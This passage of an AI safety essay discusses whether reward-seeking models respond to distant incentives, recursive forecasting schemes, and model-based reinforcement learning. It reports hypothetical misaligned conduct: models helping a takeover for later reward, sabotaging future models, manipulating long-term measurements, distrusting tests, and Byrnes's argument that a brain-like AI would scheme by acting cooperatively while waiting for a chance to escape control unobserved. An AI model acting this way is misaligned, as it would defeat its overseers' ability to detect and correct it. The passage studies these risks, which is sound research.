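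The test requires the AI to believe the offer, but the AI may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If the developers do train against what the test reveals, the AI may learn only to distrust such tests, and its suspicion would then look like far-sightedness.

Mallen asked in the title of a February 2026 post whether reward-seekers will respond to distant incentives, and the essay from May explains why the answer matters. Whoever ends up in control of powerful AI could go back and reward earlier models for having helped, using almost no resources. A model that values such a reward might start acting for whoever it expects to win, even if nobody contacts it. Carlsmith has raised the related possibility that a short-sighted model might suspect it is in a simulation run by a later AI, which rewards it for helping with a takeover. But Mallen thinks many reward-seekers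 may ignore anything years away, because their training performance depended only on more immediate results. They would then be less likely to sabotage future models, since the benefit would come too late to matter to them.

Short-sightedness would also make a model less useful for long-range questions, because a model that cares only about scores it can get soon has little reason to forecast carefully what will happen in ten years. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) proposes avoiding this by rewarding the model for how well it predicts its own next forecast. Only the last forecast is scored against the real outcome. For a ten-year question with yearly forecasts, each of the first nine is scored against the following year's, and the tenth against the event itself.

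This has the same structure as TD learning, with the model's later predictions in place of a critic's. It should have the same weakness, since a bias shared by every forecast can pass along the chain until the real result arrives. According to the May essay, the practice might also make the model more responsive to long-term incentives that the developers do not control, and the damage could be greater if the model found a way to manipulate the long-term measurements. Mallen therefore advises against making long-term incentives the majority.

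### Ten-year plans and immediate rewards

People show that a learner can pursue aims much further in the future than its rewards. Food, pain and praise act on a person within moments, yet people spend ten years qualifying for a profession. Some also care about the very distant future, though evolution has run for only a few billion years and can't have favoured anyone for consequences a trillion years away. Human brains learn differently from today's AI systems, so this is evidence that such aims can arise, but not of how likely they are in a language model.

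Sutton's explanation of the startup example is that a value function raises its forecast as the founder makes progress. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, adds a learned model of how the world responds to actions. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be a not-yet-invented variation on *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*. The critic does the same job as Sutton's value function. "Model-based" means that the system also learns a model of the world, which it can use to work out where a plan leads before trying it.

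Adding a world model helps the critic evaluate outcomes that a person has never experienced. A critic trained only on a first-time founder's own past would have little basis for predicting a successful sale. With a world model, the founder can imagine the sale, and the critic can score it by its likeness to things the founder already values, such as security or other people's admiration. The founder can also react faster. If a rival is about to give the same product away, the founder can read the news, work out the consequences and abandon the plan that afternoon. A critic without a model would lower its forecast only if earlier experience had linked such news with failure. In the discussion under *Non-myopia stories*, one commenter notes that experimenters use this kind of rapid adjustment to test whether animals and algorithms learn with a model.

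A planner can also take larger steps. At γ = 0.99 per day, the founder's sale, ten years away, has almost no weight. If the same discount applies instead to each step of a plan with ten steps of about a year each, the sale keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of its weight. Nobody knows whether brains discount per step, but discounting this way could let an objective that looks short in clock time support a decade of work.

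Both accounts still depend on which outcomes the value function has learned to rate highly. Byrnes counts something like a drive to feel liked or admired among people's innate rewards. On that view, a captured revolutionary who endures torture to protect a secret is still responding to reward, because the prospect of admiration can outweigh the pain. A founder might likewise work for years toward a sale mainly for the admiration it would bring, and lose interest if the admiration came early. The model and planning extend how far ahead the founder can look, but the value function determines which outcomes the founder pursues.

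Byrnes's essay applies the same design to AI. It argues that rewards based only on outwardly visible things, such as the AI's actions and the state of the world, would lead a brain-like AI to *scheme*, meaning to act cooperatively while secretly looking for a chance to escape control. Such an AI could learn from its rewards that getting caught is bad, then use its world model to plan for a time when nobody could catch it.
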